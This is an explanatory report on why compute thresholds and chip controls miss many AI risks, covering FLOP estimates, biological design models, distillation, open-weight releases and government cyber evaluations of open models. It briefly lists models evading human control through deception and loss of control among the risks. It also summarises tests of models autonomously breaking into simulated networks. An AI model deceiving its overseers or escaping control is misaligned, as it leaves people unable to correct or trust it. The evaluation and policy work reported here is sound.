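# AI risks that compute governance cannot reach

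## What is compute governance, and which AI risks was it built to catch?

Compute governance tries to make artificial intelligence safer by regulating the computation behind it. "Compute" means both the chips that do the calculations and the amount of calculation a developer uses for a model. Governments can limit who may buy the most powerful chips, require data centres to check who is renting them, or impose legal requirements on every model trained with more than a set number of operations. The United States started restricting chip exports for this purpose in October 2022. The European Union and two American states have since written training compute into their AI laws.

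The people who designed these rules were worried about models with specific dangerous abilities. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the first legal text with a compute threshold, listed models that would make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, models that enable powerful cyberattacks, and models that evade human control by deception. They expected such abilities to appear first in the largest general-purpose models, which only a handful of companies can afford to train. Many other AI risks do not start in a giant data centre.

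### Training, inference and the visibility of large clusters

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and training sets their values. To train a language model, software has the model predict the next fragment of a text (a token, about three quarters of an English word), measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of predictions, the model can write code or answer questions about chemistry. Developers then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller amount of chosen data. Inference means using the finished model. The weights stay fixed while chips calculate an answer to a user's question.

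Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models available, takes thousands of specialised chips working on a single job for weeks or months. The chips are normally close together because they have to exchange results constantly. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the fullest case for compute governance. It gives the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. A facility on that scale needs permits, a power allocation and up to several billion dollars. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023.

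The supply of chips is even more concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for the designs. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up roughly one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. A government can therefore regulate them without affecting phones, cars and games consoles. It can't control the other ingredients of AI in this way, because anyone can copy a dataset, an algorithm or a file of weights at almost no cost, and the original owner may never know.

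Inference is harder to detect than training, even though there is more of it. Amazon's cloud division put inference at 90% of its workload. But that work is spread across many separate requests, and a single copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips. A regulator who watches large clusters will notice a company serving millions of customers but miss one person running one copy. Sastry and colleagues consider this the main reason to regulate at the training stage. Once the weights exist, someone can publish or steal them, and after that nobody can expect to find every machine that runs them.

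Satellite images show a data centre but not the jobs running inside it, and most large data centres mainly do work other than training. To learn about a particular training run, a government needs the developer or cloud provider to report it, so it has to set a reporting threshold.

### How to count a training run

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition of two decimal numbers. For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

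C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights (also called parameters) and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per weight per token. Making the guess takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how each weight contributed to the error takes about four more. The formula assumes that every weight is used to process every token. Some large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and for those N is the number of active weights.

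Take a model with 30 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (30 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a serious model, and training it takes a little over a quarter of the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models begin. A model trained on the same 15 trillion tokens would need about 111 billion parameters to reach the EU threshold, and about 1.1 trillion to reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold that American legislators have preferred.

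The other way to count operations starts from the hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow developers to estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations a second, and the Commission's own examples assume 50% utilisation. At that rate, training the 30-billion-parameter model takes 1.5 million chip-hours, or a month on 2,000 chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take all 20,000 chips in the Amazon cluster nearly four months.

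Sastry and colleagues wrote that renting enough compute for a 10^26 FLOP run would cost "no less than" $100 million at early 2024 prices. But the rental price and utilisation in their footnote give $100 million for a run the size of GPT-4's, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and over $500 million for 10^26. At either price, no university laboratory would cross the 10^26 threshold by accident.

Which compute counts toward a model's total is partly a legal choice. The European Commission wants developers to count everything that contributed to the model's abilities, including fine-tuning and generating private synthetic training data, and it accepts estimates within 30%. It excludes failed experiments, safety testing, and the compute that went into the "parent" model in distillation. Distillation trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, so a distilled model can owe much of its ability to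 compute that its own total excludes.

### The thresholds and their legal standing

| Rule | Training compute | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | more than 10^25 FLOP | Duties apply since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | more than 10^26 operations | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | more than 10^26 operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
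| US Executive Order 14110 | more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |

The European rule is the most elaborate and uses two thresholds. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The European Commission chose it because developers use roughly that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters. It is only indicative, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP does not count if it can only transcribe speech. Above the higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities". Its provider must then evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the higher threshold,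 which can be before training has finished because providers plan such large training runs in advance.

A provider can contest the presumption, but it must prove that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model. It can also designate a model below the EU's 10^25 threshold if the model's capabilities or impact match those of models above it.

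The EU AI Act's compute threshold is becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and governments. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The law did not change the compute threshold. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page still sets it at 10^25 and allows the Commission to amend it as algorithms and hardware improve.

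Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

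Compute thresholds have had a less steady history in the United States. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government and to share their safety test results. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024, no publicly known model had crossed that threshold, and one had crossed the lower threshold for biology. California's legislature then passed SB 1047, which combined the 10^26 threshold with a cost above $100 million, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) traces this history in detail. A year after the veto, Newsom signed a lighter successor, SB 53. It keeps the 10^26 threshold, requires transparency and incident reports from developers above it, and reserves heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework,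 for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Now that the federal order is gone, the only compute thresholds left for AI developers in the United States are in state laws.

Controls on the chips themselves apply before training starts. The American export rules of October 2022, tightened a year later, barred the sale to Chinese organisations of the most AI-relevant chips and of advanced equipment for making them, with an exception for consumer products such as gaming chips. Buyers tried to get around the rules by smuggling chips, buying chips just below the controlled specification, and renting computing time on machines outside China. The renting prompted proposals for cloud providers to check their customers, as banks do under "know your customer" rules. Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require such checks for foreign customers who rent enough compute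 for a 10^26-operation training run, but that requirement ended when the order was revoked. Export controls and customer checks limit who gets large amounts of compute, but they do little once a legitimate customer has finished a model.

### What the defenders conceded, and what the critics added

Sastry and colleagues acknowledged a limit to their own proposal, writing that compute governance seems most appropriate where the risk comes from a small number of hugely compute-intensive general models. Specialised models can be dangerous with far less compute. To show how little such a model may need, they cited AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, which outperformed humans at its task but took fewer than 10^23 operations, at most about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. The drafters of Executive Order 14110 evidently saw the same problem, since they set the threshold for biological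 models a thousand times lower than the general one.

The authors also conceded that people can run a finished model on much cheaper hardware than its training required, and that small changes after training can undo a developer's safety work. They concluded that compute rules could not reliably reach the hardware used for low-compute models, and that other policies would be needed for those models.

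Part of this gap is deliberate. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving consumer hardware and small-scale computing out of the rules, because monitoring them would mean monitoring nearly everyone. They accept that many risky capabilities will become achievable on "ungovernable" compute as the cost of training a model to a given standard falls.

Their case for going ahead anyway rests on timing. As long as more compute keeps producing better models, the newest capabilities should appear first at a few large developers whom governments can watch. Everyone else gets them later, and society can use the interval to build defences. This argument is reasonable, but it holds only if the interval is long enough and somebody uses it, and a compute rule guarantees neither.

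Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, thought the concessions did not go far enough. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models regularly outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier. Better data, fine-tuning and more compute at inference also improve models a great deal, and a count of training operations misses much of that improvement. No one can predict the scale at which a specific dangerous ability will appear, so she saw no scientific basis for setting a threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. She concluded that the thresholds as written were shortsighted and likely to fail. If governments kept them, she wanted thresholds that change over time and an index that combines compute with other measures of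 risk.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler put the opposing case the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. On their view a threshold is a first filter and was never meant to measure risk. It picks out the models that deserve a closer look, and evaluations of what those models can do should then determine what the developer has to do about them. Compute suits the first step because a developer can estimate it before training starts, an outsider can check it afterwards, and it spares small companies and universities. Pistillo and colleagues also describe the threshold as a filter and a trigger for scrutiny, and say outright that training compute does not track all the risks of AI. (The agreement is less independent than it looks, since Heim is a co-author of all three defences.)

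The two camps largely agree on the facts. Even the European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" in the document that sets out how to apply it. They disagree about how much harm a crude filter does, which depends on the kind of error it makes. If it catches a harmless model, the developer fills in forms and may persuade the regulator to exempt it. If it misses a dangerous model, no evaluation follows, because only models that the filter catches go on to that step. The argument that thresholds are only a first filter answers the complaint that they are imprecise, but it does much less to address the risk from models below them. The EU can partly address that risk by designating smaller models, provided that the Commission hears about them in time. California wrote its threshold into the definition of a frontier model and left any change to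 the legislature.

### The wider set of risks, and a test of reach

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which an international panel of experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, offers a convenient inventory of what can go wrong. It sorts the risks into three families:

- **Malicious use:** AI-generated content in fraud, blackmail and other crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons.
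- **Malfunctions:** systems that are unreliable in ordinary use, and loss of control, where an AI system operates outside anyone's control.
- **Systemic risks:** effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, which come from wide adoption and need no villain and no fault in any one model.

Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control are the risks that appear both on this list and in Biden's order. They are grave, which is why so many people put so much effort into compute rules. But they are a minority of the list's entries, and even for these risks, much depends on who is using which model on what machine.

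A compute rule reaches a risk if it can prevent, delay or detect the harm by acting on computation. Whether it can depends on the answers to four questions.

1. **Does the harm need much compute?** What counts is the whole route to the harm, from the point where the wrongdoer starts. A person who begins with somebody else's finished model does not have to pay for its training again.
2. **Is that compute concentrated enough to see?** Ten thousand chips in one building are easy to find. The same capacity spread across homes and offices is invisible for practical purposes.
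3. **Does the rule act before the harm?** A duty to report a training run comes early enough to stop a dangerous release. It comes too early to reveal what a customer will do with the model two years on.
4. **Does the rule bind the actor?** A company that sells in Europe has to answer the Commission. A criminal group does not, and the EU AI Act exempts military and national-security uses.

If even one answer is "no", compute governance will usually fail to prevent the harm. Suppose a large American company uses 10^26 FLOP to train a model that it plans to sell in Europe, and the model would give real help to someone building a biological weapon. The run needs a vast cluster, the cluster is visible, the company must notify the Commission before the model goes on sale, and the fines are large enough to matter to the company. All four answers are "yes", and compute governance was built for this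 case. Now suppose the 30-billion-parameter model from the calculation above had the same dangerous ability. Its month-long training run on 2,000 chips would stay below every general threshold in the table. Unless the Commission had some other reason to designate the model, no law with a compute threshold would require anyone to test it for that ability before release.

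## Can dangerous models be trained below the thresholds?

The 30-billion-parameter model that excels at biological weapons is hypothetical, but developers have real ways to produce a dangerous ability in a training run that falls below every threshold. They can train a specialised model, using all the compute on one subject. They can use better training methods, which reduce the compute needed for any given ability year after year. Or they can train a small model on the answers of a large one and benefit from the compute that another developer used to train it.

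### Specialised models in biology

DNA is a sequence of four chemical letters and a protein is a sequence of amino acids, so developers can train a model on either in much the same way as on text. Some of these models predict what shape a protein will fold into, or what a mutation will do to it. Others generate new sequences. Biologists want them for drug discovery and research on inherited disease. Zakaria (2026) warned in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that the same models could help someone develop new pathogens or get around existing countermeasures.

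Many dangerous models take very little compute to train. AlphaFold 2 took less than 10^23 FLOP, and RoseTTAFold, a popular open protein-folding model, took a tiny fraction of that. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) estimates that RoseTTAFold took at most 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or four weeks on eight chips, for about $10,000. That is at least 27,000 times less than the EU's 10^25 threshold and 270 times less than the 10^23 threshold for biology in Biden's executive order. The paper concludes that compute rules are impractical for tools like this.

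Developers have since trained much larger biological models. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, give these estimates:

| Model | Trained on | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 1 | DNA, mostly bacterial | 1.26 × 10^22 | 0.1% |
| xTrimo | Proteins | 6.0 × 10^23 | 6% |
| ESM3 (largest version) | Proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11% |
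| Evo 2 | DNA from all domains of life | 2.25 × 10^24 | 23% |

Evo 2 comes from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research centre in California, and the chip company Nvidia. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Training used less than a quarter of the compute that triggers the EU's strictest duties, and anyone can download the model.

Biden's order would have covered some of these models. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* noted that xTrimo exceeded the order's biological threshold by a factor of six. No law in the earlier table has replaced that threshold. The European rules cover general-purpose models, so they may not apply to a model that processes only DNA sequences, regardless of how much compute it used.

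A new biological threshold would also have trouble picking out the right models. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, with reported training compute from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. Epoch concluded that compute does not appear to be the main bottleneck in this field, where progress depends more on having enough good data. It suspects that compute may matter even less for the abilities that could be misused. Bigger models don't reliably perform better, either. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes a benchmarking study in which general-purpose DNA models were worse than specialised ones at predicting how active a gene will be.

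### What biological models have designed

Evo 2 can take the opening stretch of a natural genome and generate a continuation about as long as the original. Brixi and colleagues used it to generate mitochondrial genomes, a small bacterial genome and a yeast chromosome. Nearly 70% of the genes in its bacterial drafts resembled known protein families, compared with 18% for Evo 1. Those drafts existed only on a computer, and the resemblance does not show that the genes would work.

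Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) describes how scientists fine-tuned the model on the genomes of bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria, and used it to design new ones. Of the 285 designs they tested, 16 reproduced and suppressed the target bacteria. The institute calls its phages the first AI-designed organisms validated by experiment. The purpose was medical, since phages may one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

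Evo 2's developers took precautions that no compute rule required. They excluded from the training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. They then tested the model and found that its predictions about human viral proteins had no relation to measured results, and that its attempts to write such proteins were effectively random. They also cautioned that further training might undo this protection.

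Most developers in the field do much less. Only 3.2% of the models in Epoch AI's survey have any documented safeguard. Over half of those are frontier language models like GPT or Claude, and without such models the figure falls to 1.4%. Of all the models surveyed, 2.5% have a documented risk assessment. Epoch used AI to extract most of its data, but staff checked every safeguard the AI reported, so any errors are probably safeguards the AI missed. Most of these models may pose little danger, but some plainly need safeguards. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* follows up a Global Risk Index that RAND built with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. That index rated 23% of the most capable tools high for potential misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source.

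Unlike a chatbot, a biological model also cannot recognise a request for a weapon and decline it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that biological models cannot infer a user's intent, so most of the protection has to come from outside the model, such as limits on who may use it.

Universities build the vast majority of the biology models in Epoch's survey. Supporters of compute thresholds count it as an advantage that the thresholds don't affect universities, but in biology this leaves most of the field uncovered.

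### The reply that a design is not a weapon

The best-known warning about low-compute models comes from chemistry. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers had a small American company's drug-discovery software look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. In under six hours, on the company's own server, it listed about 40,000 candidates, including known nerve agents. The job used far less compute than any compute threshold. But the researchers didn't make any of the molecules. To turn the list into a chemical weapon, someone would still have to find out which ones a chemist could produce, and then produce them without being caught or killed.

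Biological designs face the same obstacle. *From prompts to genomes* distinguishes a fluent genome from a feasible one. A generated sequence may look natural and still fail, because a working virus has to copy itself, package its genes and suit its host. The more a design differs from known sequences, the less a scientist can learn by comparing it with them. In the phage experiment, for example, 269 of the 285 designs failed, although the genome had only 11 genes. In another test, Arc's scientists designed stretches of DNA meant to behave differently in two types of human cell. Only 4 of 24 showed more than a twofold difference.

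This is a good reply to the claim that a downloaded model puts a pandemic within a hobbyist's reach. It is less reassuring about skilled groups, since one success in 18 is workable for a laboratory that can run hundreds of tests. It also doesn't support compute governance. If laboratory work is the barrier, the useful controls are on laboratories, materials and orders of synthetic DNA, and a rule about chips adds little.

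The computer work also requires less and less expertise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the large AI developers, reports in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that AI agents can already choose and operate several biological tools. These agents are language models that carry out multi-step tasks with other software. A user who could not run a protein-design program may soon be able to ask an agent to do it. Compute rules can partly address this risk, because the most capable agents run on frontier models whose developers are covered by the rules.

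### How fast does a given ability get cheaper?

General-purpose models can also fall below a threshold. Researchers keep finding better architectures, cleaner data and more efficient training methods, so each year a developer needs less compute to match a given older model. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, and estimates of its speed differ greatly.

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites two older estimates of how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls. The compute needed to match a famous image classifier fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimate a halving time of 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 13 months), which is 2.7 times less compute each year, usually rounded to three. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports a range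 of 3 to 60 times a year across more recent work.

The estimates differ largely because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues looked at how well models predict text, over roughly a decade of research. The highest estimates come from testing finished models on knowledge and reasoning, and comparing the least compute anyone has needed to reach a given score with the least needed a year later. That comparison counts every source of improvement, including better data, fine-tuning after the main training run, and distillation. Its starting point also tends to be a model that used more compute than necessary, because the first company to reach a score usually wanted the best model it could get, and only later developers tried to reach the same score with less.

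Test scores can also overstate what small models can do. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, analysed over 5,000 open language models and found that the size needed for a given average score had fallen about tenfold in a year. He acknowledged a widespread suspicion that developers tune models to the tests. His figure also measures size rather than training compute, and a model with a tenth of the parameters can take just as much compute to train if it is trained on ten times as many tokens.

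Whichever rate is right, the arithmetic is simple. Suppose an ability costs C₀ FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor g each year. After t years, it costs

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

To find when the cost has fallen tenfold, set g^t = 10 and solve for t:

t = ln 10 / ln g

The table applies this to an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, the threshold in California and New York. The last column shows when, by the same formula, it would take 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the amount the hypothetical 30-billion-parameter model used in a month of training on 2,000 chips.

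| Annual fall in compute | Time until it costs 10^25 | Time until it costs 2.7 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times (image classifiers, 2012–2019) | 4.4 years | 6.9 years |
| 2.7 times (language models, central estimate) | 2.3 years | 3.6 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 3.3 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 11 months |

A legislature that acts within two years might keep up with the 3-times rate. At the 60-times rate, the compute needed for the ability would fall below the European threshold before most parliaments had finished debating the change.

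The formula holds only if g stays constant, and at the high end it can't stay constant for long. If the compute needed fell 60-fold a year, a 10^26 FLOP training run would shrink to about 10^17 FLOP in five years, which one H100 chip could finish in under five minutes. Nobody expects to train a frontier-grade model that quickly. More likely, the compute needed falls steeply just after a new ability appears, then more slowly. The formula also requires that improvements work equally well at every scale, that the compute needed has no lower limit, and that new methods reach everyone. Leading laboratories keep many of their methods secret, so outsiders may lag behind the published rate.

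*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by restricting compute for research. It estimates how much compute the original experiments used for 36 innovations in the training of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Even a cap of eight H100 chips per researcher or developer would have permitted about half of these innovations. The experiments that introduced the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on eight much older chips.

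The study understates the compute needed to develop new innovations, because it counts only the experiments in the published papers. It leaves out failed attempts and much of the work of proving that an idea holds up at scale. The compute behind new innovations is also growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a cap might block more of them in future. Even so, half of the innovations in the catalogue would have been possible under a limit of eight chips, and no government has proposed a limit close to that strict for ordinary research.

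### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation needs two models, a strong teacher and a weaker student. The developer sends the teacher many questions, collects the answers, and fine-tunes the student to reproduce them. If the teacher writes out its reasoning, the student can also learn from the intermediate steps. A developer who has the teacher's weights can also train the student on the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next token, which carries more information than the finished text. Customers of a closed model usually get only the text, which is often enough for distillation.

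Developers train reasoning models partly by trial and error. The model attempts a problem many times, and training reinforces the attempts that end in the right answer. Distillation saves compute because the student model gets good solutions from the start and skips most of this search.

Muennighoff and colleagues showed in *s1* (2025) how little compute it can take to improve a model's reasoning. They took a 32-billion-parameter open model from the Chinese company Alibaba and fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions with reasoning from one of Google's models. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or roughly 10^19 FLOP. On a 30-question American mathematics competition, the model's score rose from 8 correct answers to 17, partly because they made it reason for longer. OpenAI's first public reasoning model, then a few months old, averaged about 13, but it was still clearly ahead of the fine-tuned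 model on a test of graduate-level science.

The half hour of computing covers only the fine-tuning of this reasoning model. Alibaba had already trained the base model on about 18 trillion tokens, using about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The fine-tuning adds almost nothing to that total, which is about a third of the EU's threshold.

DeepSeek, another Chinese company, got better results with a similar amount of compute. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, roughly matched OpenAI's full o1 model on the same competition. DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, whose training compute Brixi and colleagues put at 3.28 × 10^24 FLOP. The company reported chip costs of about $5.6 million for V3's final training run and $294,000 for turning V3 into R1, excluding earlier research and failed experiments. It then used R1 to train a model with only 7 billion parameters, which scored 55% on the competition, about the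 same as *s1*, a model more than four times as large. Newer models score higher than all of these, but these models showed early on that strong reasoning does not require a training run above 10^25 FLOP.

Biologists distil models too. Arc Institute describes a group that compressed Evo 2 into a smaller model for studying how DNA folds inside a cell. The smaller model needs 500 times less time and memory than the original, but does a much narrower job.

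American companies now accuse Chinese competitors of distilling their models on a large scale. In February 2026, OpenAI told members of Congress that DeepSeek was using distillation to copy leading American models. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. Its researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the base model had trained on web pages, some of which contained text written by AI.

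Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because the evidence is in the private account records of the accusers, who compete with the accused. If each of the 16 million exchanges ran to 1,000 tokens, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on all of them would take about 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of the compute used to train V3 itself. A regulator who counted operations would barely notice it, and the European Commission's method leaves out the compute that went into the teacher model.

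Anthropic, however, argued that its findings strengthened the case for chip export controls, since large-scale distillation also needs advanced chips. That is true for a company that wants to process millions of exchanges and serve the resulting model to the public, but not for a project the size of *s1*.

### A fixed ability gets cheaper while the frontier gets dearer

These routes reduce the compute needed for existing abilities, but they don't give a small developer the best model in the world. Sastry and colleagues argued that compute governance can buy time because the compute needed to train a GPT-4-level model falls every year, while the compute needed to train the most capable model keeps rising, so only a few companies can stay at the frontier.

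*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, up from about 30 in April 2025. But its median estimate is that only 14 to 16 models will be within a factor of ten of the largest training run at any one time.

Monitoring frontier models gives defenders useful time when a harm depends on the most capable systems. Some attackers may need such systems because their targets' defences are also improving. A criminal trying to break into a well-defended bank, for example, faces security staff with the latest models, so last year's model may no longer be good enough. Fears about losing control of AI also centre on the most capable systems.

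Other harms need only a fixed level of ability, because the target doesn't improve. The human immune system, for example, doesn't get stronger as models do. If a model can help design a dangerous virus today, an equally capable one will be just as dangerous in five years, when far more people can afford to train it. Much fraud is similar, since a cloned voice only has to fool a worried parent, and parents don't become harder to fool each year. Old software that nobody updates also stays open to the same attacks. For all these harms, a compute threshold can at best delay when the ability becomes widely available. At the extreme, according to Barnett, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

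Legislators could set the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. The regulator would then have to examine about 15 models instead of hundreds. But the threshold would rise each year while the compute needed for any given ability fell, so models that could help design a virus would fall below the threshold sooner than if it were fixed.

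## Can anything be done once model weights are public?

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to copy, run and modify, so someone who can't afford to train even a small model can download one. *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, by the newsletter Transpacifica, observes that Chinese companies now supply nearly all of the world's up-to-date open language models.

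### Why nobody can take a release back

A developer can delete its own copy of the weights and ask websites to stop hosting other copies, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can keep it and pass it on. Even if training took thousands of chips in a data centre that regulators knew about, rules on training can no longer restrict the model because its training is finished.

After releasing a closed model, its developer can watch for misuse, ban a customer, strengthen a weak safeguard or switch the model off. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, describes these options as permanently lost once the weights are public. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) make the same point in *Beyond the Binary*, although they favour a middle way between fully open and fully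 closed models. AISI's earlier guide, *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, notes that halting downloads can still slow a model's spread, and that a developer can draw users away by offering a safer replacement.

The best open-weight model therefore sets a minimum level of capability available to everyone with the hardware to run it. If C_i is the capability of model i and r_i is its release date, the minimum at time t is

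F(t) = max { C_i : r_i ≤ t }

The list of released models only gets longer, so F can rise or stay level but can't fall. A government can only influence future releases. Each subject has its own minimum, because the best open model for hacking may not be the best for biology. Harm can also fall while F stays level, for example when companies patch the software that a model can attack.

### How far behind the frontier are open models?

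The gap between open and closed models is usually measured as the number of months since the best closed models performed as well as the best open model does now. Epoch AI calculates this lag from its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The lag averaged about three months in its analysis up to October 2025. Since January 2026, it has averaged four months.

The four-month lag may understate how far open models are behind closed ones. The average gap since January was 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Closed models improve in jumps, so the lag in months depends heavily on when the last jump happened.

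The same data show how little the training thresholds have to do with this minimum:

| Model | Weights | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | closed | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| GPT-5 | closed | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | open | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | open | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
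| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | open | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5, well inside the margin of error, using about an eleventh of the compute. Epoch AI rates its compute estimate for GPT-5 as speculative, but the figures for the three open models are firmer, and all are below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

### The cyber tests

A general index is a poor guide to any particular danger, so AISI measured the lag in hacking ability. In July 2026 it published results from two kinds of test on two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

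One test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Of these, 18 suited a technical person with little security experience, and only 8 required an expert with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

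The other kind was a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to break into by itself. AISI's range "The Last Ones" represents a company with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released a little under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and hadn't been the best model of its time.

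AISI put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It gave several reasons for caution:

- The range results are weaker evidence, because AISI has far fewer ranges than short tasks. A model that stalls may lack hacking skill, or it may just be bad at long jobs.
- The ranges have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded company.
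- AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, which probably understates them slightly.
- The results say nothing about other subjects, such as biology.
- Two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually large advances in April 2026. The lag measured on earlier models doesn't show whether open models will repeat those advances, or when.

The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length run on the range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker who can run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run may not need the better model. However, V4-Pro's runs got less far, and repetition won't help if the model lacks the skill for a particular step.

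### Kimi K3 and later models

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together before that happened. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), compares it with GLM-5.2 and the strongest American models:

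| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that the model exploited to run its own code, out of 41 | not stated | 0 | 20 on average |

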